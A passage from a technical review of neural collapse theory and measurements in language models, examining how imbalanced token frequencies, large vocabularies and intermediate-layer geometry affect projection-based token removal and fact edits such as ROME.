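- With parts of speech as the categories, the information estimated from one model predicted identity dispersion in another for all 12 ordered pairs of models.
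- Extending the analysis to about 25,000 tokens gave the same direction in 12 of 12 further combinations.

Within-token variance, however, showed no consistent relation with conditional information. Conditional information therefore explains differences in a component that holds only a small part of the variance, but not the much larger share within tokens. Abrahao attributes that share to features also storing context needed for the rest of the predicted distribution, which is plausible but harder to test.

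The correlation also fits the two-context example, in which the class means move apart as the context becomes more decisive. In Abrahao's data, identity dispersion was greatest in categories where context nearly determined the token, such as those resembling determiners ("the", "a") or sentence openings. These tokens should be the closest to collapse, but identity dispersion made up at most 29% of the variance in any such category, and the rest was within tokens.

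### Would longer training produce collapse?

One argument suggests that next-token prediction might still allow neural collapse. Language is ambiguous, but a context of several hundred tokens will rarely occur twice in the training data, so it appears with only one next token. As *Structure Before Collapse* points out, most long contexts therefore resemble the unambiguous examples of an image dataset. If every context has only one next token, the theory of subspace collapse reduces to ordinary neural collapse, with one cluster per next token. A model trained long enough to memorize these next tokens could then collapse on its training text.

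*Structure Before Collapse* tests this on three artificial languages, with transformers that train for 10,000 passes over a fixed set of examples. In the simplest language, there are 800 inputs and eight possible answers, and each input always has the same answer. For example, the answer to "768 dark_red small_circle" is always "red_circle". The number makes each input unique.

After about 30 passes, the features were grouped by shared attributes. Inputs for "red_circle" lay closer to those for "red_square" than to those for "blue_square", although the answer labels contain nothing that relates the first two. Later this structure faded and the features approached a simplex, especially in the larger models. The two more complex languages followed the same sequence but kept traces of the earlier structure at the end. In the language with a nested grammar, these traces were strongest in the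 narrowest models.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why broad groups appear early. It starts from a table with a 1 wherever a token follows a context and a 0 elsewhere, then subtracts each column's average. The main patterns in the resulting table correspond to broad distinctions. In a small dataset about organisms, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The paper shows that, for a simplified loss, training learns stronger patterns first, which would make broad categories appear before fine ones.

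Real language models start out similarly and then diverge. Abrahao tracked the variance shares during training in Pythia and OLMo-2, using the same categories at every checkpoint. In six sizes of Pythia, the share of variance between categories started at about 3% and peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 steps. In most sizes it then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. By the end of training, at step 143,000, it had risen by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six sizes. It recovered only slightly in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In Pythia-1B it declined overall after its peak and ended at 4.6%, for reasons Abrahao could not identify.

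The one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 trained on far more text and followed much the same course:

| Tokens seen | Variance between categories |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| About 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

Abrahao set four criteria before running this analysis, and the results met three of them. The fourth required the categories' CDNV to rise by at least 30% from its early minimum, but it rose by 21%, from 3.33 to 4.05. In Pythia, the categories were also tightest within roughly the first thousand steps.

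In both studies, category structure peaked early and then declined, but a different structure replaced it in each. In the artificial languages, the features for each answer clustered more tightly and the answers became more equally separated, so the variance shifted from categories to individual answers. In Pythia, the variance shifted to differences among contexts with the same next token. Their share rose from 66–68% at the peak of category structure to more than 83%, so the models moved away from collapse while their predictions continued to improve.

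In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also found that the geometry of Pythia and OLMo models reverses course during training while the loss falls steadily. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions the features use, without dividing the features into classes. It dropped during the first steps, then expanded two- to threefold, then shrank again. Because effective rank can shrink either when classes tighten or when they spread along fewer directions, the final contraction does not establish that collapse has begun.

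A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the model relies on many feature directions. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance cut Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on science questions from 90% to 20%, while removing those ten and keeping the rest left it at 89%. Low-variance directions can therefore carry most of the information the model needs, so any edit that treats them as noise calls for caution.

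The artificial languages favor collapse more than real training does, because the models are trained repeatedly on a small dataset in which each input has only one answer. *Structure Before Collapse* also analyzes a simplified model that ends in the simplex only if it scales its features to unit length. Otherwise, the semantic arrangement persists.

No one has trained a large language model for thousands of passes to see whether it collapses, so collapse remains possible on text that the model has memorized. Such a model would probably predict new text badly. Suppose a context leads to one word 60% of the time and another 40%, but the training text included only the first, and the model gives it 99% and the other 1%. Its expected loss on new text is 1.85 nats, compared with 0.67 for a model that gives the correct probabilities, so developers have good reason to stop training long before that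 point.

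## Unequal token frequencies and very large vocabularies

Even if every context determined its next token, a language model's geometry would differ from an image classifier's because some tokens are far more common than others and there are many more tokens than feature dimensions.

### Rare classes can merge

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. At that rate, the most common of 128,000 tokens would occur 128,000 times as often as the rarest.

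Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied imbalance with an unconstrained features model. They limited the average squared length of the features and of the head rows, as a stand-in for weight decay. Each common class had $R$ times as many examples as each rare class. For $R=1$, they proved that the best solution is a simplex ETF. As $R$ grows, the rows of the rare classes turn toward one another, and in numerical solutions they become identical at a finite value of $R$. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse, and they proved it only in the limit of infinite $R$. It happens because the common classes dominate the loss, so the limited length is best used to separate them.

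They then trained image classifiers on ten classes, with fewer images in three, five or seven of those classes. The head rows of the rare classes merged once $R$ was large enough, and in one type of network the threshold closely matched the prediction. In another test, they kept the same five or six images per rare class and added images only to the common classes. Accuracy on the rare classes fell at $R=1000$.

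If two tokens' rows merged, POUR's projection could not remove one token and keep the other. The two tokens would have the same logit in every context, and projecting out their shared row would set both logits to zero.

These experiments do not show at what imbalance a language model's rare tokens would merge. The threshold rises when the limits on length are looser and when there are more rare classes, and a language model has tens of thousands of rare tokens.

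### The SELI geometry

In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) worked out what replaces the simplex when a network classifies every training example correctly despite the imbalance. They call it simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI). It starts from a table $\hat Z$ with a row for each class and a column for each example. Each entry is $1 - 1/C$ if the row is the example's correct class and $-1/C$ otherwise.

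In an unconstrained features model with vanishing weight decay, they prove that the best logits equal this table, up to scale. The inner products between head rows are the entries of

$$G=(\hat Z\hat Z^\top)^{1/2},$$

and those between class means are the entries of its pseudo-inverse. The proof needs at least $C-1$ feature dimensions and covers data with two class sizes.

For a small case, take two common classes with 49 examples each and two rare classes with one each. Three contrasts between the classes determine $G$:

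| Contrast | Unit vector | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| One common class against the other | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | √49 = 7 |
| Common classes against rare ones | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | √25 = 5 |
| One rare class against the other | (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | √1 = 1 |

To get $G$, we multiply each unit vector by its own transpose, weight the result by the strength, and add the three matrices. A common row has squared length 7/2 + 5/4 = 4.75, and its inner product with the other common row is −7/2 + 5/4 = −2.25. Their cosine is therefore −2.25/4.75 = −0.47. The same calculation gives the other entries:

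| | Common classes | Rare classes | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of head row | 2.18 | 1.32 | Equal |
| Cosine between the two head rows | −0.47 | +0.43 | −0.33 |
| Length of class mean | 0.35 | 0.74 | Equal |
| Cosine between the two class means | −0.18 | −0.82 | −0.33 |
| Cosine between head row and class mean | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1 |

The features still shrink to their class means, so NC1 holds, and the correct logit still exceeds every other logit by the same margin, 1. But NC2 and NC3 fail. The rows for rare classes are at an acute angle to each other, while the means of those classes point in nearly opposite directions. Projecting a rare class's row out of its mean would leave 64% of the mean's length.

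Here is what an input at the removed class's mean would produce after POUR's projection:

| Removed class | Retained common classes | Retained rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| One common class | 0.11 | −0.05, −0.05 |
| One rare class | 0.29, 0.29 | −0.57 |

POUR's theorem predicts a tie among the retained classes. Removing a common class comes fairly close to a tie, but removing a rare class favors both common classes over the other rare class by 0.86. On inputs from the retained classes, removing a rare class also disturbs the comparison between common and rare classes by 0.29, compared with 0.05 for removing a common class.

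With more classes, the angles change much less. If half the classes are common and half are rare, the formula that Thrampoulidis and colleagues give for the cosine between two rare rows simplifies to

$$\frac{s-2}{s-2+C},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{R+1}{2}} .$$

For $C=4$, it rises to 0.84 at $R=1000$. For $C=128{,}000$, it is only 0.002 at $R=128{,}000$, but common rows would be about 19 times as long as rare ones. If this pattern held in a language model, unequal lengths would be a bigger concern than merged rows. This is only a rough guide, because no language model has 127,999 feature dimensions or token frequencies that fall into two groups.

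SELI and minority collapse occur under different conditions. A network with minority collapse cannot reach zero training error because it cannot tell the merged classes apart. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that when training reaches zero error with very weak weight decay, the rows for rare classes merge only as the imbalance goes to infinity. They also prove that the strength of weight decay changes the shape of the solution when class sizes are unequal, rather than only its scale, as it does with equal classes.

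Their image classifiers approached SELI much faster than they approached a simplex, but convergence to SELI got worse as imbalance increased, even in networks trained far past zero error. The head rows matched the theory better than the features did.

SELI predicts that common classes have shorter class means, which is consistent with measurements of language models, where frequent tokens tend to lie nearer the overall mean. In the 14 models that Abrahao measured, the correlation between a token's frequency and its distance from the overall mean ranged from −0.25 to −0.38, although sampling error could account for part of this correlation.

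### Weight decay and the size of a category

An editor may want to remove a whole category of tokens instead of one. For categories, imbalance has a second source, which Abrahao identified. Categories differ in occurrence mass, or how often their tokens appear, and in type count, or how many different tokens they contain. Suppose category $k$ contains $T_k$ tokens, and let $\bar w_k$ be the average of their head rows. The weight-decay penalty on those rows splits exactly into two parts:

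$$\sum_{c\in k}\|w_c\|^2 = T_k\,\|\bar w_k\|^2+\sum_{c\in k}\|w_c-\bar w_k\|^2 .$$

The first part of the penalty comes from the component that all the rows share, and it grows in proportion to the type count. A shared component of length 1 adds 10 to the penalty in a category of ten tokens and 90 in a category of ninety. Occurrence mass does not enter the penalty and affects training only through the prediction loss.

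With two categories, we can solve for the average rows exactly. Assume that the choice of token within a category does not depend on context and that all its tokens are equally common. Predicting the category then depends on the average rows only through their difference, $\Delta=\bar w_1-\bar w_2$, plus a fixed offset. The cheapest way to produce a given $\Delta$ is

$$\bar w_1=\frac{T_2}{T_1+T_2}\,\Delta,\qquad \bar w_2=-\frac{T_1}{T_1+T_2}\,\Delta .$$

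If one category has ten distinct tokens and the other has ninety, their average rows are 0.9Δ and −0.1Δ. The penalty is $(10 \times 0.81 + 90 \times 0.01)\|\Delta\|^2 = 9\|\Delta\|^2$, compared with $25\|\Delta\|^2$ for an even split. The length of each average row is inversely proportional to the number of distinct tokens in its category, regardless of how often the category occurs.

For more than two categories, Abrahao proves a weighted version of SELI in the limit of vanishing weight decay. The centered table subtracts category $k$'s share of all token types, $T_k/\sum_j T_j$, from the logits of that category's examples, whereas ordinary SELI subtracts $1/K$ for $K$ categories. Type count is still the main influence on the lengths, but it no longer determines their exact ratios. In one example with three categories, the most common category had the largest penalty weight and the shortest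 average row, whereas ordinary SELI would give it the longest.

Abrahao tested the prediction on the head rows of four models, using two samples of the vocabulary and 10, 20 or 50 categories. In all 24 combinations, categories with more vocabulary tokens had shorter average rows, with a median rank correlation of −0.54. All 24 correlations stayed negative after controlling for occurrence mass, with a median of −0.50. The correlation between row length and occurrence mass, controlling for the number of vocabulary tokens, was positive in a third of the combinations and negative in the rest.

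The effect was much weaker than in the two-category solution. That solution has a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so with ten times as many tokens, the average row is one tenth as long. The measured slopes ranged from −0.03 to −0.36, so the same increase makes the row 7% to 56% shorter.

Averaging could produce this pattern even without weight decay. When more rows are averaged, their differences cancel more completely, so the average tends to be shorter. The slope would be −0.5 for rows with nothing in common, and shallower for rows that share a component. All the measured slopes fall between −0.5 and 0. Averaging random groups of rows of the same sizes would show how much of the slope averaging alone explains. Abrahao acknowledges that attributing the pattern to weight decay would require training models without it.

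Whatever the cause, unequal average rows mean that the categories do not form a simplex, so POUR's proof does not cover removing a whole category by projecting out its average row.

### Too many tokens for equal angles

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens cannot form a simplex ETF in 4,096 dimensions, however balanced the data and however long the training. Take $C$ vectors of length 1 with the same cosine $q$ between every pair. Their matrix of inner products is

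$$(1-q)I+q\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Unless all the vectors are identical, this matrix has rank at least $C-1$. Vectors in $d$ dimensions cannot produce a rank above $d$, so $C\le d+1$. The limit applies to every common angle, not just the simplex angle. With 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,097 tokens could have equal angles.

The Welch bound gives the smallest overlap that more vectors can have. It follows from the same matrix of inner products. The squares of all its entries must sum to at least $C^2/d$, because its diagonal sums to $C$ and its rank is at most $d$. Subtracting the $C$ diagonal entries and dividing by the number of ordered pairs, $C(C-1)$, gives a minimum for the mean squared cosine. Its square root is

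$$\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{C-d}{d\,(C-1)}} .$$

For 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions,

$$\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{123{,}904}{4{,}096\times127{,}999}}\approx 0.0154 .$$

At least one pair must therefore have an absolute cosine of 0.0154 or more. This minimum corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees, so the unavoidable overlap is small. Random directions have a typical cosine almost as small, $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.0156$, but their closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.10.

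Some arrangements meet the bound exactly, with every cosine equal to $+\kappa$ or $-\kappa$. Even then, projection would not be safe for every token, because a removed row could overlap positively with some retained rows and negatively with others.

Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After scaling the head rows to length 1, they found a mean squared cosine of roughly $1/d$, so typical pairs of tokens in these models overlap about as little as $d$ dimensions allow.

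However, the mean squared cosine can roughly match $1/d$ even when tokens are crowded together in some regions. If each of the 128,000 tokens had 20 close neighbors with a cosine of 0.5, those neighbors would add only 20 × 0.25/128,000 ≈ 0.00004 to the mean, which is 16% of $1/4096$.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to compress and reconstruct artificial data whose features varied in frequency. Frequent features got longer vectors that were nearly perpendicular to one another, while rare ones got shorter vectors that overlapped more. Rare tokens might be crowded in the same way, but this is less certain because the artificial model could fit around $d^2/2$ nearly perpendicular features. For $d=4{,}096$, that is 8.4 million, enough for the whole vocabulary.

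### Softmax codes and even spread

*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a form of collapse for vocabularies that are too large for a simplex. NC1 and NC3 still hold in this form, but the head rows are arranged as a softmax code. A softmax code is an arrangement of unit vectors that maximizes the smallest distance between any vector and the nearest weighted average of the others. These distances are useful because each one equals the largest margin by which any feature of length 1 can favor that row over all the others.

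The form of a softmax code depends on the number of classes:

- With $C\le d+1$, it is a simplex ETF.
- With $d+1<C\le 2d$, the best distance is exactly 1. Placing the rows on the coordinate axes, in both directions, achieves it.
- With more classes, no general formula is known. In two dimensions, the rows are evenly spaced around a circle.

A large vocabulary need not make tokens hard to separate. Jiang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the best achievable distance, which is 0.496 for 128,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, compared with just over 1 for a simplex. Wu and Papyan measured how evenly class means are spread, and even spread is a looser alternative to the simplex.

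An arrangement of class features that is good for classification can be bad for removing a class by projection. Jiang and colleagues trained an image classifier with two-dimensional features on cats, dogs, automobiles and trucks. The ideal arrangement is a square, with each class perpendicular to two others and opposite the third. In all five training runs, cat and dog were next to each other, so each was opposite a vehicle. If we remove "cat" from the ideal square by projection, "dog" keeps its full length, but the vehicle opposite "cat" moves to the origin and the network can no longer recognize it.

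When Jiang and colleagues forced the cat and dog classes to be opposite each other, accuracy was 89.95%, versus 91.90% and 92.13% in the other two arrangements. Training thus tends to put similar classes near one another, which helps the classifier. A language model's rows would probably crowd around groups of similar words for the same reason.

The theory also gives weaker support for NC3 than the definition suggests. Its ideal feature points from the nearest weighted average of the other head rows toward the feature's own head row, and this direction can differ from that of the head row itself. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two directions agree in two dimensions, and also when $C\le d+1$, but only conjecture that they agree more generally. For a full vocabulary, one of POUR's premises is therefore unproved even in the idealized model.

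Their proofs also assume balanced classes, vectors of fixed length, and training with a softmax temperature (the number that divides the logits) approaching zero. In their main test, they trained an image classifier with only ten dimensions on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. All three properties approached their ideals when the temperature was low. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows that depth alone can favor softmax codes, so a shortage of dimensions is not their only possible cause.

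None of these theorems covers a language model, which has both unequal classes and too few dimensions. SELI requires enough dimensions for a simplex, and the theory of softmax codes requires equal classes. Abrahao's extension allows unequal categories, but only if there are few enough to fit in the available dimensions.

### Which tokens are riskiest to remove

The logit-shift formula from POUR's projection shows how both departures affect an edit. If $q_i$ is the cosine between the removed row $w_u$ and a retained row $w_i$, and $z_u$ is the removed token's logit before the edit, the retained logit changes by

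$$-\,q_i\,\frac{\|w_i\|}{\|w_u\|}\,z_u .$$

A crowded region makes $q_i$ large. Suppose all the rows have the same length and the removed token's logit is 10. A neighbor with a cosine of 0.5 to the removed token loses 5 from its logit, which divides its odds against an unaffected token by about 150. A token with a typical cosine of 0.0156 gains or loses 0.16, which changes its odds by 17%. The damage falls mainly on close neighbors, such as the capitalized form of the same word. Someone who removes "Seattle" may also want to remove "SEATTLE", but not "Portland".

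A token's rarity matters if it changes the length of the token's row relative to other rows. If a rare token has a short row, a feature needs a larger component along that row to produce the same logit, and the projection deletes that entire component. At equal cosines and logits, removing a row half as long changes the other logits twice as much. SELI and the artificial model of Liu and colleagues both give rare classes shorter rows, but the lengths in a particular language model have to be measured.

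A rare token is a strong candidate in few contexts, so the greater damage from removing it may affect little text. But making its logit very negative also shifts the other logits in the opposite direction, which can change predictions even where the token had almost no chance of appearing.

An editor can find the vulnerable tokens from the weights alone by computing

$$\frac{w_i^\top w_u}{\|w_u\|^2}$$

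for every retained token $i$, which takes one multiplication of the output matrix by a vector. The difference between any two of these values, multiplied by $z_u$, is the change in the log odds between those two tokens.

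## Intermediate layers, where most fact edits are made

Neural collapse describes the last layer of a network, but fact-editing methods change MLPs in much earlier layers. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, they usually edit layers 4 to 8.

It is not obvious which classes should collapse at that depth. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name. In both "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the token after the name is "is". If the features at layer 5 had collapsed by next token, the two landmarks would have the same key, and no change to the matrix could edit a fact about one without affecting the other. Editing would benefit from collapse by subject instead, where each subject has nearly the same key in every sentence and different subjects have different keys.

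### Why depth favors fewer directions

All four properties of neural collapse have versions for lower layers. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) defines NC1 at a given layer as the share of that layer's total variance that lies within classes. Its version of NC3 compares the class means with the weights applied to that layer's features, rather than with the output matrix. According to *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024), the first study of collapse below the last layer dates from 2023 and found NC1 in intermediate layers too. In networks that predict numbers instead of classes, Rangamani and Unal found a matching pattern mainly in the layers near the output, and only when they trained with weight decay.

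Most of the theory uses the deep unconstrained features model, which passes the free features $H_1$ through $L$ weight matrices instead of one, with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. Training minimizes the squared error plus weight decay:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\big\|W_L\,\sigma(\cdots W_2\,\sigma(W_1H_1))-Y\big\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\|H_1\|_F^2+\sum_{l}\|W_l\|_F^2\Big).$$

Collapse is the best solution with two classes or two layers. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* that it is not the best with three layers and at least ten classes, or with four or more layers and at least six classes.

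Weight decay spread over many layers penalizes the number of directions a network uses more than the strength of each one. Suppose a signal along one direction has to reach strength $s$ after passing through $L$ factors. The sum of squared weights is smallest when each factor is $s^{1/L}$, which gives a sum of $L\,s^{2/L}$. Quadrupling the strength multiplies this sum by $4^{2/L}$, which is 4 for two factors but only 1.32 for ten. A deep network can therefore keep the sum smaller by using a few strong directions instead of many weak ones.

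The solution that beats collapse uses this by sharing directions between classes. For ten classes, it uses five directions and gives each class a different one of the ten possible pairs. In the intermediate layers, the means of two classes that share a direction have a cosine of 1/2, and the means of two that share none are perpendicular, so NC2 fails. If we projected out one class's mean, the mean of each class that shares a direction with it would lose a quarter of its squared length, and the means of classes that share none would lose nothing.

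Súkeník and colleagues also proved that the best solutions in this model still satisfy NC1, shrinking every class to a point at the last layer. The language models measured so far lack even this property.

Training does not always find the best solution. In experiments by Súkeník and colleagues, strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers favored solutions with fewer directions, while weak weight decay and wide layers often led to ordinary collapse. Garrod and Keating extended the result to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024). They argue that collapse remains common because it occupies more of the loss landscape than competing solutions.

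Garrod and colleagues showed in 2026 that depth has a similar effect even without weight decay. They studied linear layers, where the logits are a product of matrices. If we scale each matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1, the product has norm $(K-1)^{-L/2}$ for a collapsed network with $K$ classes, and $r^{-L/2}$ for one that uses only $r$ equally strong directions. With ten classes and $L=4$, a network that uses two directions has logits $(9/2)^2\approx 20$ times as large as a collapsed network's. Its classes are closer together in angle, but the larger logits make its predictions more confident, which lowers the training loss.

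As depth goes to infinity, the best solution of the type analyzed spaces the classes evenly around a circle, which is the softmax code for two dimensions. Projecting out one class's direction would then leave all the other classes on a single line. But collapse is still a local optimum, and wide layers steer early training toward it.

### What residual connections change

Neither of these models has residual connections, which let each layer of a transformer add to the hidden state instead of replacing it. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that with residual connections, the best solutions approach collapse at the last layer as the network gets deeper.

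The proof relies on residual layers being able to move features with almost no weight decay penalty. In one dimension, a residual layer with weight $x$ multiplies its input by $1+x$. To multiply the input by $e^a$ over $L$ layers, each layer needs a weight of about $a/L$, and the squared weights add up to only $a^2/L$. In a very deep network, the weight decay on the body therefore hardly matters, and the problem reduces to the unconstrained features model with a single output matrix, where collapse is optimal. Consistent with the proof, when Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 passes over small image datasets and a set of movie reviews, collapse at the last layer strengthened with depth.

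The result provides little information about the layers that fact editors change. It extends to any fixed number of layers at the end of the network, such as the last three, but not to a fixed fraction of the depth. In the network that the proof constructs, successive groups of layers move one training example at a time, so a quarter of the way through the network, most examples have not moved yet. Súkeník and colleagues expect that a better network would move all the examples together and collapse gradually.

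*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a gradual process of this kind for linear layers, in which each layer multiplies the within-class variance by a factor below 1. If the factor were 0.9, 43% of the initial variance would remain after layer 8 of a 32-layer network, and 3% after the last layer. So even a model that had collapsed at the last layer could be far from collapse at the intermediate layers where most fact edits are made.

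A pretrained language model violates several assumptions of each theory:

| | Deep model with weight decay (2024) | ResNets and transformers (2025) | Deep model without weight decay (2026) | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starting features | Free vectors | Computed from the data | Free vectors | Computed from text |
| Class sizes | Equal | Equal | Equal | Very unequal |
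| Labels per input | One | One | One | Often several |
| Width | At least the number of classes | At least the number of classes | At least the number of classes | Far below the number of tokens |
| Solution described | One with lower loss than collapse | The one with the lowest loss | The limit of endless training | Training stops early |

The 2025 proof covers the architecture closest to that of large language models, but for MLPs with at least two matrices, as in standard transformers, it requires weight decay to weaken as the network gets deeper. Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse in language pretraining. The theory therefore gives no reason to assume collapse at layers 4 to 8.

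### Predictions become readable before they align with the head

Measurements of language models show what the middle layers have instead. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested how early a model's final prediction can be read from its hidden states. They used eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One method multiplies a layer's hidden state directly by the output matrix, after the usual normalization. The other first applies a linear map plus a constant, which they trained separately for each layer to reproduce the model's final output. They divided the layers into three stretches according to how the directions that this map reads change with depth, and counted how often each method's top choice was the token the model finally predicted:

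| Stretch of the network | Average share of depth | With a trained map | With the output matrix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | Rises from about 20% to 35% | About 1% |
| Middle | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Last | 21% | Rises further | 30–50% |

Much of the early success may come from common word pairs, because the hidden state after one layer still mostly reflects the current token. Even so, the gap between the two methods is large through most of the network. If Llama-3-8B follows the same pattern, layers 4 to 8 lie around the boundary between the first two stretches, where the output matrix alone recovers almost nothing. A row of that matrix is therefore a poor guide to the direction that represents its token at those layers. This comparison doesn't test the layer-by-layer version of NC3, which compares features with the next layer's weights instead of the output matrix.

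Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, found the same order of events in seven Llama and Gemma models. The models classified short texts after seeing eight labeled examples in the prompt. At every layer, Yang and colleagues measured separability, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on some of the hidden states and tested on the rest. They also measured alignment, or how closely the direction that separates two labels matches the difference between the labels' head rows. Separability rose quickly in the early layers, and alignment rose only after separability had leveled off.

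They also proved that, with two labels, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the separability that the best possible direction would achieve. The model reaches that limit if the difference between the two head rows points along the best direction and no other token outscores both labels. Two of their experiments show how far apart separability and accuracy can be:

- Without the eight examples, Llama-2-70B's accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower, but its hidden states were nearly as separable.
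- Switching off the 10% of attention heads that most strongly copied labels from earlier examples cut accuracy from 80.6% to 2.5% and left separability largely intact. Switching off the same number of random heads left accuracy at 79.1%.

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, found the late alignment in Llama-3-8B. When they multiplied the model's hidden states by the output matrix, the plausible tokens narrowed to the task's labels only in the later layers. Both studies measured hidden states at the last position of a classification prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden states at the subject's name in a factual sentence.

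In contrast, He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report that every layer improves prediction by about the same factor. They had earlier described a similar law for how classes separate in ordinary multilayer networks. For language models, they fitted a linear regression from the features at each layer $l$ to the next token and measured the share of variance it failed to explain:

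$$\mathrm{PR}_l\approx\rho^{\,l-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1 .$$

In He and Su's main results, $\log \mathrm{PR}_l$ fell almost linearly with layer number in models from GPT-1 to Llama 3, with correlations of −0.983 or stronger. They conclude that all layers deserve equal weight in explaining what a model learns, which would count against editing only a few.

But the regression predicts the token's index in the vocabulary, which the tokenizer assigns. Words with neighboring indices may have nothing in common, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model can predict the next word. The effect is also small. In GPT-1, $\rho\approx 0.993$, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% over the 12 layers. The law also doesn't measure collapse, because a regression can predict the index perfectly from one direction while each token's features spread widely in all the others.

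### Concepts separate at several depths

For concepts, there are measurements that convert directly to CDNV. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, through 35 models. For each concept, Henry fed the models 250 pairs of contrasting texts and calculated the separation at each layer:

$$S=\frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}} .$$

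Squaring and inverting this gives CDNV $=1/S^2$. In GPT-2 XL, the highest separation for any concept was 1.17, for credibility at layer 45 of 48. That corresponds to a CDNV of 0.73, which is far from collapse. The other six concepts were best separated between layers 13 and 25, where their CDNV was even higher.

Many concepts had more than one peak, with an average of 2.2 distinct regions per concept and model. Henry compared the separating directions at the shallow and deep peaks in 34 cases, and the average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41. The direction an editor estimates at a shallow layer is thus mostly different from the one that separates the same concept at a deeper layer, and projecting it out at the shallow layer may not remove the concept from the rest of the network.

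An editor also cannot rely on one model to locate where a concept separates in another. The first version of Henry's paper reported that concepts appear in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 between each model's order and the overall order, but the figure fell to 0.05 in the August 2026 version. Choosing each concept's main region by its highest peak raises it to 0.43, so the result depends heavily on how that region is chosen.

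*From Compression to Expression* (2025) found a different profile again, using a version of CDNV that treats all prompts demonstrating the same task as one class. These classes tightened through the early layers and spread out again in the later ones. CDNV can therefore be lowest in the middle of a network for one set of classes but not another, so an editor has to measure it for the classes that matter to the edit. None of these studies reports CDNV for subjects, the classes that fact editors would most like to see collapse.

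### Why separability is weaker than collapse

Classes can be separable despite a high CDNV, and separability does not guarantee that the head, or an editing formula, uses the direction that distinguishes them. Suppose an MLP has three-dimensional keys, and the editor has collected keys for two landmarks, each from two sentences:

| Key | Score from a misaligned head | Edit strength, key from one sentence | Edit strength, averaged key |
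|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, (1, 0, 10) | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Space Needle, (1, 0, −10) | −9 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Eiffel Tower, (0, 1, 10) | 9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, (0, 1, −10) | −11 | −1/3 | 0 |

The landmarks are perfectly separable, because the first coordinate is larger for one and the second for the other. They are also very far from collapse, with a CDNV of 50, because each has a variance of 100 and the squared distance between their means is 2.

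The second column shows a classifier whose two rows differ by (1, −1, 1), where a positive score means "Space Needle". The third coordinate is unrelated to the landmark but outweighs the other two, so the classifier gets half the cases wrong. The hidden states that Yang and colleagues studied have a similar problem before alignment improves.

The last two columns give the edit strength, which is the fraction of the requested change that each key receives, computed with ROME's formula using these four keys as the stored keys. If the editor takes the target key from the first sentence alone, the edit has full strength in that sentence but only a third of its strength in the other sentence about the Space Needle. It also changes the output for the Eiffel Tower in both sentences. If the editor instead averages the two Space Needle keys, the target key is (1, 0, 0), and the edit has full strength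 in both Space Needle sentences without changing the output for the Eiffel Tower.

If the third coordinate were always zero, the landmarks would have collapsed and a key from any one sentence would be enough. Without collapse, the editor needs enough sentences to average out the irrelevant variation, and enough stored keys to estimate which directions vary most. Meng and colleagues average the target key over several texts that end with the subject's name. Averaging two sentences cancels the variation exactly in the example, but some would remain in a real model.

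### What an edit in the middle layers can rely on

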